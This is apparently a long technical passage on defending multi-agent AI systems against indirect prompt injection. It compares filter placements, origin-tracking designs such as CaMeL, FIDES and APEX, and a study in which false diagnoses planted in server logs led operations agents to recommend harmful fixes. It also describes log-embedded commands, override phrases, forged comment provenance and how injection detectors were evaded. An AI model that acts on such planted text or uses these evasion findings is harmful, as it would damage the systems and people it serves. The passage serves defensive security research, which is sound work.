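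Saltzer and colleagues give two reasons why a shared layer may do a job less efficiently. Applications that don't need the function still incur its overhead, and the layer has less information than they do. They compare a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. In a live call, a short gap is better than a delay while the network resends a damaged packet, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. In a recorded message, accuracy matters and the delay hardly does. Identical packets may therefore need different treatment. Similarly, the firm's support staff and its repair agent need the same customer message treated differently.

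A fair objection to using this argument against a bus filter is that an agent has no decisive test for hostile text, whereas a file transfer can compare checksums at the end. An earlier filter might therefore catch something that the agent's own filter would miss. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and they accept that encrypting all network traffic can be worthwhile for the separate purpose of stopping a misbehaving program from leaking data. A bus could similarly enforce an organisation-wide rule that refuses any event without an integrity label, and it wouldn't need to understand the text to do so.

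The bus also falls short of complete mediation, a principle from the 1970s that every access to every protected object must be checked, because agents read files, search results and their own notes without going through it. One bad deletion rule on the bus can also blank out every team's error reports at once. The firm can limit that damage by filtering events when the bus delivers them instead of when it stores them. The log then keeps the original text, engineers can correct a bad rule, and an agent that replays January's messages in June gets them through June's filter.

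### Where an agent reads

A filter in the software around the model can inspect text just before the model reads it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, describes a defence that does this and then checks each tool call before it runs. It calls the first check the "last boundary before model reasoning". Events, looked-up records, files and stored notes all cross this boundary, so one filter can check them all if the software sends every one through it. The filter can also examine the combined text, which helps when an attacker has split an instruction between a support message and an error report.

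In this position, the filter has the most useful information about which agent will read the message. It can pass the customer's whole message to the triage agent, because that agent can only write tickets. It can give the repair agent a placeholder or a short quotation marked as outsider text. Neither choice changes what the support staff can see.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for tool results and identifies two drawbacks, delay and false alarms. A check that adds seconds to every tool call makes an interactive agent unusable. The delay matters less for an agent that starts at night in response to an error report, though it would still noticeably slow a repair with fifty tool calls. False alarms are more serious because they can break an agent's work without anyone noticing. If the filter withholds the one line that identifies the fault, the repair agent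 may fix something else and report success.

An attacker can still get past the filter with wording it doesn't detect. A more ordinary risk is that an agent has no filter because the colleague who subscribed it to the bus didn't know it needed one. A failure at this position exposes only one agent, but that is still serious if the agent runs commands.

### Between agents

The firm could also put its filter at the ticket, where text passes from the triage agent to the more powerful repair agent. The filter's designer would know what both agents do, which makes strict formats practical. A ticket could name the affected component from a fixed list, give an error code and point to the lines of code involved, with no free text. A stranger could still influence which component the triage agent picks, but could hardly pass an instruction to the repair agent that way.

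However, the repair agent often needs the steps that reproduce a fault, and those are free text. A detector would have difficulty checking them once the triage agent has paraphrased the stranger's words. OWASP warns web developers that changing text after cleaning it can easily undo the cleaning. An agent that rewrites everything it reads could do the same, so a clean result at the gateway doesn't guarantee that the ticket is clean.

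The firm's tickets also go to the reporting agent, and a product manager may well want the customer's own words. The restriction therefore belongs on the connection to the repair agent, so the ticket can stay complete. The restriction fails if the repair agent can open the original support message through a link in the ticket, or if the two agents share a folder. Each new agent also adds connections. Three agents that can all write to one another have six, and ten agents have ninety.

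### The action check

An O'Reilly essay argues that most AI security effort wrongly focuses on text, when the harm comes from actions. An attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, but whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In the essay's example, a procurement agent proposes to approve a $1.2 million invoice. Ordinary code rejects the call because the limit is $50,000, regardless of what persuaded the agent.

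An action check covers every route by which text can arrive, including routes the firm has forgotten, and it leaves the text intact for other readers. However, it must also cover every route by which the agent can act. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design in which tools act only on a valid permit. Its test program includes one direct path that skips the permits, and the forbidden effect went through on that path while every check on the normal path worked correctly. The repair agent could have many such paths. For example, if the firm guards its deployment tool but lets the agent run any command, the agent can probably call the deployment service from the command line. O'Reilly's essay makes the related point that a check can decide whether an agent may run a program, but only a sandbox or a restricted network limits what the program then does.

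The check also needs actions with a clear structure, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. Ordinary code can compare the recipient of the reporting agent's email with a list, but it can't assess the body. A stranger can therefore do some harm by getting a false statement into the body, without causing any forbidden action.

Even a well-structured action can be wrong. *APEX* (2026) describes an agent that has to pay Alice but must look up her account number. A rule against letting outside data influence payments would stop this legitimate payment, while a rule that only checks whether payments are allowed would accept an attacker's number. Checking where the number came from only partly helps. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 attacks, each using a value that came from a trusted source but that the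 user had never asked for. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through. A stricter check stopped all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Their own system, which checks both the provenance of each value and whether it matches the user's request, stopped every attack.

That last remedy works less well for event-driven agents. The reviewer model in *PIPES* (2026) also compares each proposed call with what the user asked for, but no user makes a request when a ticket reaches the repair agent. The agent follows a saved prompt to fix the fault in the ticket, and a stranger helped to write the ticket. The comparison can still catch an attempt to read the payroll, but it will be much weaker against a harmful change to the export code, because changing the export code is the task.

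*Kairos* (2026) explains why it is so hard to reduce refusals and missed attacks together. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must decide when the agent proposes an action, with only approximate information about where the data came from and no full statement of what the operator wants. It therefore errs towards either refusing legitimate actions or missing attacks. *Kairos* instead proposes holding the effects in a staging area and judging them before they become final. This suits the repair agent, whose code changes can wait on a branch. If the monitor refuses a held effect, it must tell the agent, or the agent will carry on as if the change had happened.

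A person can make that final decision, though reviewing takes some attention. Jarmak recommends showing the reviewer the exact action, its target and the evidence behind it, and warns that people who see a stream of nearly identical requests learn to approve them by reflex.

### The arithmetic of coverage and stacked filters

It is natural to respond to six imperfect positions by using several of them. Suppose the firm installs five filters and each catches 70% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all five is

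$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

or 0.24%. If all five miss the same attacks, the share is 30%, and four of the filters have added nothing. Even a partial overlap does most of the damage. If one attack in ten defeats all five filters and their other errors are independent, about 10% still get through, and a sixth filter with the same weakness won't change that.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a check ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Using judges from different vendors gave no clear advantage. It therefore seems better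 to combine different kinds of check than to ask a second model the same question.

Yang also added patterns for cloud services, which reduced the pattern layer's own misses by a fifth. The new patterns caught nothing that the judges had missed, so the combined system did not improve. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the patterns alone missed 52.9%. The tests also had no attacker adapting to the checks. A real attacker would look for attacks that every layer misses, so the firm shouldn't count on the 1.3%.

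False alarms also add up, because any one filter can stop a harmless message. Five independent filters that each stop 2% of harmless messages will together stop about 9.6% of them ($1 - 0.98^5$).

A filter's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. If a central filter sees a share $c$ of the attacks and catches a share $d$ of those it sees, the share that gets through is

$$1 - cd.$$

A filter that catches 95% of the attacks that reach it but covers only 90% of the routes lets through $1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%$ of attacks, assuming that attacks are spread evenly over the routes. Making the filter perfect would reduce this only to 10%, while covering all the routes with the same filter would reduce it to 5%. The even spread is a generous assumption because an attacker who finds an unfiltered route will use it every time.

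### Central policy with enforcement at each reader

There is still a good case for a central layer. The security team maintains one policy and one log, and when someone publishes a new attack, it can update one filter the same afternoon. David C points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so failed attempts can reveal an attack early. With a single log, the team could connect an odd support message with an odd error report that arrived an hour later. Separate teams would probably have dismissed both. For a small firm with one simple agent, these advantages may well make a central layer the better choice.

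However, a central filter exposes every agent to whatever it fails to detect, applies the same rule to agents with very different powers, and misses anything that bypasses it. An attacker also needs to learn how to beat only one filter.

The firm can separate the policy from its enforcement. The security team would write the rules, choose the detector and collect the logs centrally. A small component beside each agent would apply the rules to everything that agent reads, using a description of the agent's task and permissions. One rule might be that agents able to run commands never receive free text with the outsider label. The triage agent would then get the customer's full message, and the repair agent would get the structured ticket. The component could also pass the agent's proposed actions to an action check that uses the same description of the agent's permissions.

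Full coverage is also easier this way, because the firm can list its agents more reliably than all the routes by which text might reach them. The bus could refuse to deliver events to an agent without the component, and the firm could issue the passwords for databases and the code host only to the component, so that an agent can't look anything up without it. With the figures above, moving the 95% filter from the centre to every reader would reduce the share of attacks that get through from 14.5% to 5%.

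Central policy keeps some of the weaknesses of a central filter. If every component runs the same detector, they all miss the same attacks, and a mistake in a rule reaches every agent as fast as a correction does. The design also has to specify what each component does when it can't reach the policy server. The reporting agent could reasonably keep using the last rules it received for a few hours, but the repair agent should probably stop taking tickets that contain outsider text.

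## Designs that track the origin of data

Several recent designs restrict what a stranger's text can influence, so they don't depend on a filter to judge the text's intent correctly. They record where each value came from, so a check on an action can distinguish an address that the operator typed from one that arrived in a customer's message.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent into two models and a piece of ordinary software. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

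The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends the message there. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the channel's messages in a variable that the privileged model can't read. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable.

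The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and who may read it, so Bob's address keeps the label of the chat messages it came from. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before the third step, a short Python function called a policy receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction in the channel can mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a fourth step to the program. At most it changes the contents of a variable. That could still be serious, because an attacker could substitute their own address for Bob's. The labels allow a policy to block anything sent to an address from a channel that outsiders can write to, though this also blocks messages when the address really is Bob's.

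### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may decide which branch runs, but only among those already in the program. Policies add any limits on arguments that the operator has specified.

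None of this makes the data true, and a stranger can still put a false statement in any field that the policy leaves open. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the outside data, and $\delta$ some added text that has no bearing on the correct answer. A decision $J$ has judgment integrity if, for every such $\delta$,

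$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

CaMeL doesn't stop untrusted text from biasing an agent's output when the text causes no forbidden call. For example, an author could get a better review from an agent by adding self-praise to a submitted paper.

Published results for CaMeL vary widely, even on the same benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *APEX* reports a run in which CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17% to 1.1%, compared with an undefended agent, and lowered ordinary task completion from 89% to 76%. The configuration probably accounts for much of the difference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so completion figures are hard to interpret without knowing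 which policies were in force.

CaMeL did worse on ASB-OPI, a benchmark that puts attacker-controlled tools next to legitimate ones, where 13.8% of attacks succeeded. On a subset of cases, an adaptive attack raised the success rate from 10.8% to 26.3%. CaMeL's weaker performance on this benchmark is probably partly because it relies on tools working as described.

Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps, because it raises a variable's secrecy label only on the branch of the program that actually runs. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged, because that variable keeps its public label. They built an alternative in which the software that calls the model comes with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy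 checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the last result. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. The model's context also has a label, which is the lowest label of anything the model has read in that run.

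When a tool returns a field that is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. This resembles field abstraction, except that the agent can still use the text. The model can pass the variable unopened to another tool, or query a quarantined model about the contents and store the answer in a new variable. It can also open the variable, which lowers the label of its context for the rest of the run.

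Software outside the model checks each tool call before it runs. If the tool requires level $r_0$ of the context and level $r_i$ of argument $a_i$, the call goes ahead only if

$$L(\text{context}) \ge r_0 \quad \text{and} \quad L(a_i) \ge r_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

An email tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. A second policy protects secrecy by allowing a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

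Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
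| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real success. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables isn't enough by itself. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

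The zero result shows only that the policies work when the labels are right. To get a clear baseline, the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A firm can't label its data this way, because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

One banking task shows how narrow the guarantee is. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because a trusted field showed a large amount, and it changed the password without opening the untrusted subject line. The agent was guessing, but it broke no rule because no untrusted text had influenced its decision.

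The two designs also differ in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because FIDES sends the planning model the full history at every step. Qu and colleagues also say that someone has to write a policy for each new tool, which becomes impractical when an agent uses a large collection of third-party tools.

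### Restricted types and patterns for events

FIDES can also record how much information a value could hold. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and free text has no such limit. Constrained decoding enforces these limits by preventing the model from producing anything outside a given format. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action while blocking untrusted free text from influencing it.

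Suppose a quarantined model reduces each support message to one of eight categories, one of fifty components and an urgency from 1 to 5. That allows $8 \times 50 \times 5 = 2{,}000$ possible results, or about 11 bits. The stranger's text can't pass through, however it is worded, and the firm could in principle review all 2,000 results. The stranger can still choose the most harmful result, for example by getting a trivial complaint recorded as an urgent fault in the payment page. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES left this feature out, so they don't measure how many more tasks it would let the agent complete.

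The types must be narrow to give much protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding agent should see outside code only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Thirty letters, digits and underscores can still hold almost 180 bits, enough for a short English command, so they call a successful injection through this format unlikely rather than impossible.

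Two of the six patterns suit events particularly well. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a message into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The firm's support form could use it to send a password link, open a ticket or call a person. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate isolated model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and ordinary code combines the answers. If 300 error reports arrive, each model could say whether its report concerns the export button, and the code would count them. A hostile report can corrupt only its own answer, but a stranger can still distort the count by sending another 300 fake reports.

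A third pattern, context minimisation, removes a message from the model's context once the model has turned it into a structured request. This stops the message from influencing later steps, but not from distorting the request itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten case studies instead of running a benchmark, so they offer arguments about the patterns' security and usefulness but no success rates.

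### Taking tools away

At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group proposed removing an agent's tools when low-trust input enters its context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Either approach would implement the rule David C relays about dropping a model's privileges.

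Capability removal needs only one label for the whole context, so it is much simpler to build than CaMeL. The software around the model already sends a list of available tools with each request and can send a shorter one. The software must also refuse calls to the removed tools, in case the model calls one from an earlier list.

The FIDES tests give a rough idea of how much a single label limits an agent. Their basic agent with checks also had one label for everything it had read, and once that label became untrusted, the agent could no longer take actions that required trust. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many office, banking and Slack tasks as it did without the checks. It completed nearly as many travel tasks, because the policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

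At the example firm, this would mainly restrict the repair agent, since the triage agent has few tools to lose. Publishing must also count as a tool. Otherwise, the triage agent could pass the stranger's paragraph to an agent that still has all its tools. The software must either block publication or attach the outsider label to the ticket.

### APEX: what the task permits

Before the agent reads any outside text, *APEX* turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and what may determine each argument. For the payment to Alice described earlier, the contract could say that the account number must come from a lookup of Alice's details. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX works through the contract again using its records of what the tools returned, and rejects an account number that it can't derive that way. Untrusted data can therefore influence an action,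 but only in ways the task permits. APEX does this without labels that follow each value through the model.

As a second check, APEX replaces selected pieces of untrusted text with random decoy tokens, in places where a legitimate run would have no reason to copy them into an action. If a decoy appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used something the task didn't permit, so APEX blocks the action.

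No attack on APEX succeeded on five of the six benchmarks tested, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth, which hides instructions in reusable skills. Adaptive attacks on parts of three benchmarks also failed every time. APEX completed 87% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for the undefended agent, which is a small loss for a design this strict. The comparison with CaMeL calls for some caution because CaMeL performed so differently in *SecureClaw*.

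The guarantee depends on the contract matching what the user meant, and on a model choosing correctly whenever several values fit the contract. If the user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who writes in the thread can still put false facts in the reply, because the task allows the thread to influence what the reply says.

### Labels on the bus

A security guarantee for each agent does not guarantee the security of the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and pasted the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. CaMeL's labels did not carry over between agents, so text that an attacker had planted in the database became part of a trusted instruction. The notification agent then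 planned an extra email sending the applicants' data to an outside address.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions, and the data arrives in variables with its labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom use the gap that multi-CaMeL closes, so the job-applicant case is better evidence that the gap matters. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

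Multi-CaMeL assumes a tree in which each agent takes orders from one parent. Agents on a bus have no parent, but an event can still separate orders from data. Its type would select a task that an operator has saved, its data fields would hold everything else, and its metadata would label each field. FIDES already labels structured data this way, with a label on any part of a record applying to everything inside that part. CloudEvents lacks a notation for individual fields, and this convention would supply one.

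The software beside each agent should write these labels, because a misled model could write false ones. When the triage agent produces a field, the software applies the least-trusted-input rule to it. Costa and colleagues also describe a more informative label, the set $W$ of everyone who could have written the data. Sets combine by union:

$$W(\text{output}) = W(x_1) \cup \cdots \cup W(x_n).$$

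Each subscriber can compare this set with its own list of trusted writers, so the design also suits a bus that several tenants share. The set never shrinks as text is passed along, so a ticket that is copied many times may eventually list much of the company's staff.

Labels also have to outlast the run that created them. Qu and colleagues argue that they must persist across sessions, and give the example of an agent that reads a private budget for one user and later reveals it to another through its memory. An event-driven agent typically starts a new run for each event, so labels that exist only in working memory disappear within minutes. Tickets, notes, files and code changes all need to be stored with their labels, and the system should treat anything that comes back without one as outsider text. Qu and colleagues report no experiment, but their argument is consistent with memory tests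 by Zhan and colleagues, in which correct labels prevented most forbidden actions.

### Who may endorse

Labels otherwise only fall, so the firm needs a way to raise them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of involving a person. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, each requiring a sensitive action, the user can read the email and endorse it once, or approve the ten actions separately. The paper's agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES and chooses the option it expects to need fewer interruptions. Software outside the model decides when a person must be asked, so a planted instruction can't bypass this requirement.

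Endorsement is riskier on an event bus because every subscriber might rely on it. An engineer who confirms that a ticket describes a real fault hasn't agreed that another agent should execute its text. The endorsement should specify the exact text and purpose it covers, and it should be published as a separate signed event that leaves the original label in place. It also seems sensible to let people endorse text only for actions they could take themselves.

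A rule can endorse a value, meaning raise its integrity label, if the value has a restricted type, such as a category from a fixed menu. Costa and colleagues mention that a document's label could also be raised after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. This is probably a bad idea on a shared bus, because an attacker who fooled the detector once would gain a staff label that every later check accepted. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command in the agent's program, so a reviewer can find every place where a label may be raised. They also prove that raising an integrity label this way leaves the secrecy protections intact.

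### When an event sets the task

CaMeL, FIDES and APEX all start from a trusted user's request, but the firm's agents start from an event. An operator's saved prompt can replace the user's request if the event supplies only data. For instance, an operator could save a prompt to confirm each security alert and then disconnect the affected machine.

This has an advantage over a live user, because the firm can examine the plan before any event arrives. CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL program into a finite set of states and checks rules against every possible path. One of its rules is

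$$\mathrm{Always}(\text{machine isolated} \Rightarrow \text{isolation approved}).$$

If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT reports it and has the privileged model repair the program. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. An operator with a saved plan could correct such a mistake once, ahead of time, instead of having to deal with it overnight.

A quarantined model can also select one of several saved plans for an event by returning an option from a fixed list. A stranger who controls the event's content may then trigger the wrong plan but can't create a new one, so each plan has to be safe to run at the wrong time.

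The request "Fix the fault in this ticket" doesn't fit this scheme because the repair agent has to read the description to decide which commands to run. *APEX* acknowledges the same limit for a request to carry out the tasks in an email, and FIDES blocked many banking tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a file. The firm could instead let the repair agent read the whole ticket inside a sandbox with no secrets and no network access. The resulting code change would keep its outsider label until an engineer endorsed it.

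### Whether everything ends up untrusted

One objection to origin tracking is that strangers contribute to most of the firm's events. If nearly every ticket has an outsider label, the action check will refuse nearly everything or keep asking a person, who will soon approve requests without reading them. The basic agent in the FIDES tests shows that this can happen.

Labeling each field separately and keeping data in unopened variables reduce the problem considerably. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini model needed a person to step in to complete AgentDojo's tasks.

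| Agent | Human interventions in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 36% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50% |

Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, raised the last figure to 59%. The counts optimistically assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. They also compare labels with an agent that asks about everything, so labels would add interruptions at a firm whose agents currently act without asking anyone.

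How much the objection matters also depends on whether an agent has to read the untrusted text to choose its next step. Costa and colleagues judged this necessary in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. No task required it on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on websites, and Prudentia blocked every attack there without asking a person anything.

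Similarly, the firm's reporting agent can email a customer's words to the product manager without opening the variable that holds them. The triage agent can do much of its work with restricted types. The repair agent has to read the text, and the outsider label is correct for its tickets because strangers help decide what it does. An engineer therefore has to review the result.

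## An experiment on cleaning system logs before an agent reads them

An agent that diagnoses server faults may not need text written by outsiders. When a login fails, the agent needs the time, the service and the kind of error, but probably not the exact username that somebody typed. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, built a sanitisation layer on this idea and put it between an application's many services and one operations agent. They attacked the agent without the layer, then repeated the attacks with it in place.

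### From a failed request to a harmful repair

Operations agents work from telemetry, the records that a system keeps about itself. Telemetry includes logs of single events, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow one request through several services. An outsider can't edit these records but can cause the system to add new ones. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the server logs the failure, often with the requested address and other details the browser sent. Engineers want those details because they help explain the error.

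In the attack, an outsider puts a false diagnosis in one of these details and sends many requests that fail. The failures trigger an alert, which starts the agent. The agent searches the logs, finds the false diagnosis, such as a version conflict, along with a recommended fix, and adopts both as its own conclusion. It then reports the fix to an engineer or hands it to another agent that can carry it out.

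The outsider needs no special access and doesn't have to know which model or agent the company uses. The boundary that failed is between the visitor's request and the log. The logging code copies text from the request into the log by design, which did little harm while only people read the logs. In the log, the text looks like the server's own record, much as the stranger's message looked like the triage agent's ticket.

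### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues used three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a booking site (HotelReservation). All three consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network.

Two types of agent, ReAct and Flash, investigated the alerts. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can learn from past failures. Each type ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could read telemetry and run commands, and could take at most 35 actions per trial.

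Each attack aimed at one of three harmful outcomes: adding a software source that the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks to an unencrypted connection. The researchers ran all 36 combinations of three applications, two agents, two models and three outcomes five times each, on fresh machines every time. The alert went off after more than 100 failed requests in a minute.

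The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials, or 90%.

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

HotelReservation was harder to attack only when the agent ran on GPT-4.1. The only outside input HotelReservation records is the web address of each request, and URL encoding garbles ordinary sentences. GPT-4o was about as likely to accept the garbled diagnosis as a clean one, but GPT-4.1 was more likely to disregard it when it was garbled.

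The attacker's main difficulty at AstronomyShop was getting text to the agent. The shop produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, and Pasquini and colleagues attribute most of the five failed attacks there to text that never reached the agent, in the USENIX Security 2026 version of their paper.

The type of alert made little difference. With an alert for failed logins, the attack worked in all ten trials on SocialNet. When the agent ran on a schedule with no alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials across the three applications.

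An attack counted as successful if the agent's recommended fix matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone carried it out. OpenAI's o4-mini model judged whether the fixes matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The applications had no real fault. The agent might do better in a genuine outage, when the logs would also contain evidence of the real cause.

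An engineer who reviews the recommendation may not catch the error, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. For example, they looked up the exact version of the server software and included it.

### False diagnoses and commands

In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten ordinary injection phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, each followed by the same kind of harmful fix. They ran each phrase three times against the ReAct agent with GPT-4o on SocialNet, where the main attack had succeeded in all 15 trials. None of the phrases worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the runs, ignored it in 43%, and ran out of actions in the rest.

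The true difference is probably somewhat smaller than 90% versus 0%. With only about 30 runs, the true rate for ordinary phrases could be as high as 10%. Several of the phrases were also old tricks used on chatbots, such as an appeal to a fictional story, which look absurd in a server log.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs, some disguised as the company's own repair procedures. GPT-4o ran them word for word in 52.5% of trials. It resisted an entry with an obvious override marker in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented procedure in all five. Whether the text fits the agent's job therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a command.

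Still, the distinction between commands and false diagnoses is useful to defenders. An ordinary injected command is meant to give the agent a different task, whereas a false diagnosis corrupts the evidence for its existing task, so the agent keeps looking for the cause of the errors but reports the wrong one. False evidence can also be about who wrote something. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI look through the comments on an issue for a fix from the project's maintainer, and forged information about a comment's origin misled all three.

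### Three detectors

Pasquini and colleagues also tested the agent with three injection detectors: Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields, Meta's openly available Prompt Guard 2, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against simulated attackers who adapt. Each detector checked every line of output before the agent used it. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, DataSentinel caught 15%, and none of the three flagged a harmless line.

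One likely reason is that the detectors learned to recognise text that tries to redirect a model, and a false diagnosis doesn't do that. To identify the diagnosis as false, a detector would have to determine whether the server has a version conflict, which is what the agent is investigating. The defender also can't block all advice, because real software often logs suggestions, such as a reminder to renew an expired certificate.

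The researchers suggest a second reason is that detectors train mostly on ordinary prose, and logs look quite different. Shah's results support this, at least for commands. Google's Model Armor missed all 32 planted entries, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught only one. Both recognised the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it.

### How AIOpsShield works

The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, applies field abstraction to telemetry. The difficulty is finding the parts that an outsider could have written among thousands of kinds of entry, and AIOpsShield does this by experiment before the agent goes into service:

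1. A crawler records a browsing session and lists the application's endpoints, the addresses that accept input. Engineers can add any that it missed.
2. A fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, goes through every endpoint and puts a unique marker string in the fields it can alter, including ones that visitors don't normally see, such as cookies.
3. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, measurements and traces and searches them for the marker. Wherever the marker surfaces, an outsider's text could surface too.
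4. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, AIOpsShield makes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. It labels the parts that held the marker as untrusted.

If an entry has a strict format, ordinary code can derive the template. For looser log lines, a language model writes a regular expression, a formal pattern for matching text. A pattern that fits only the marker wouldn't work against a real attack, so AIOpsShield gives the model five copies of the entry with different random characters in the marker's place. It then tests the pattern on those copies and has the model write a new one if the pattern fails. Outsiders can't interfere at this stage because the defender makes all the requests. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the patterns, since passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a pattern will match every possible input.

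The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Most of these sets are small enough for an engineer to review in about a day.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares everything the agent requests with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders. An entry about a failed login might name "User#12" instead of whatever the visitor typed. The same text always gets the same placeholder, even in later runs, so the agent can still see that one name accounts for forty failed logins. AIOpsShield makes these replacements as the agent reads, so the stored logs keep the original text for engineers.

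### The repeated attacks and the agent's ordinary work

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. This is much better than any of the detectors managed.

However, the attack and the defence used the same crawler and fuzzer. If these tools had missed a field during setup, they would probably have missed it during the attack too. The result is therefore good evidence that placeholders work in the fields AIOpsShield identified, but it provides very little evidence of how many fields it misses.

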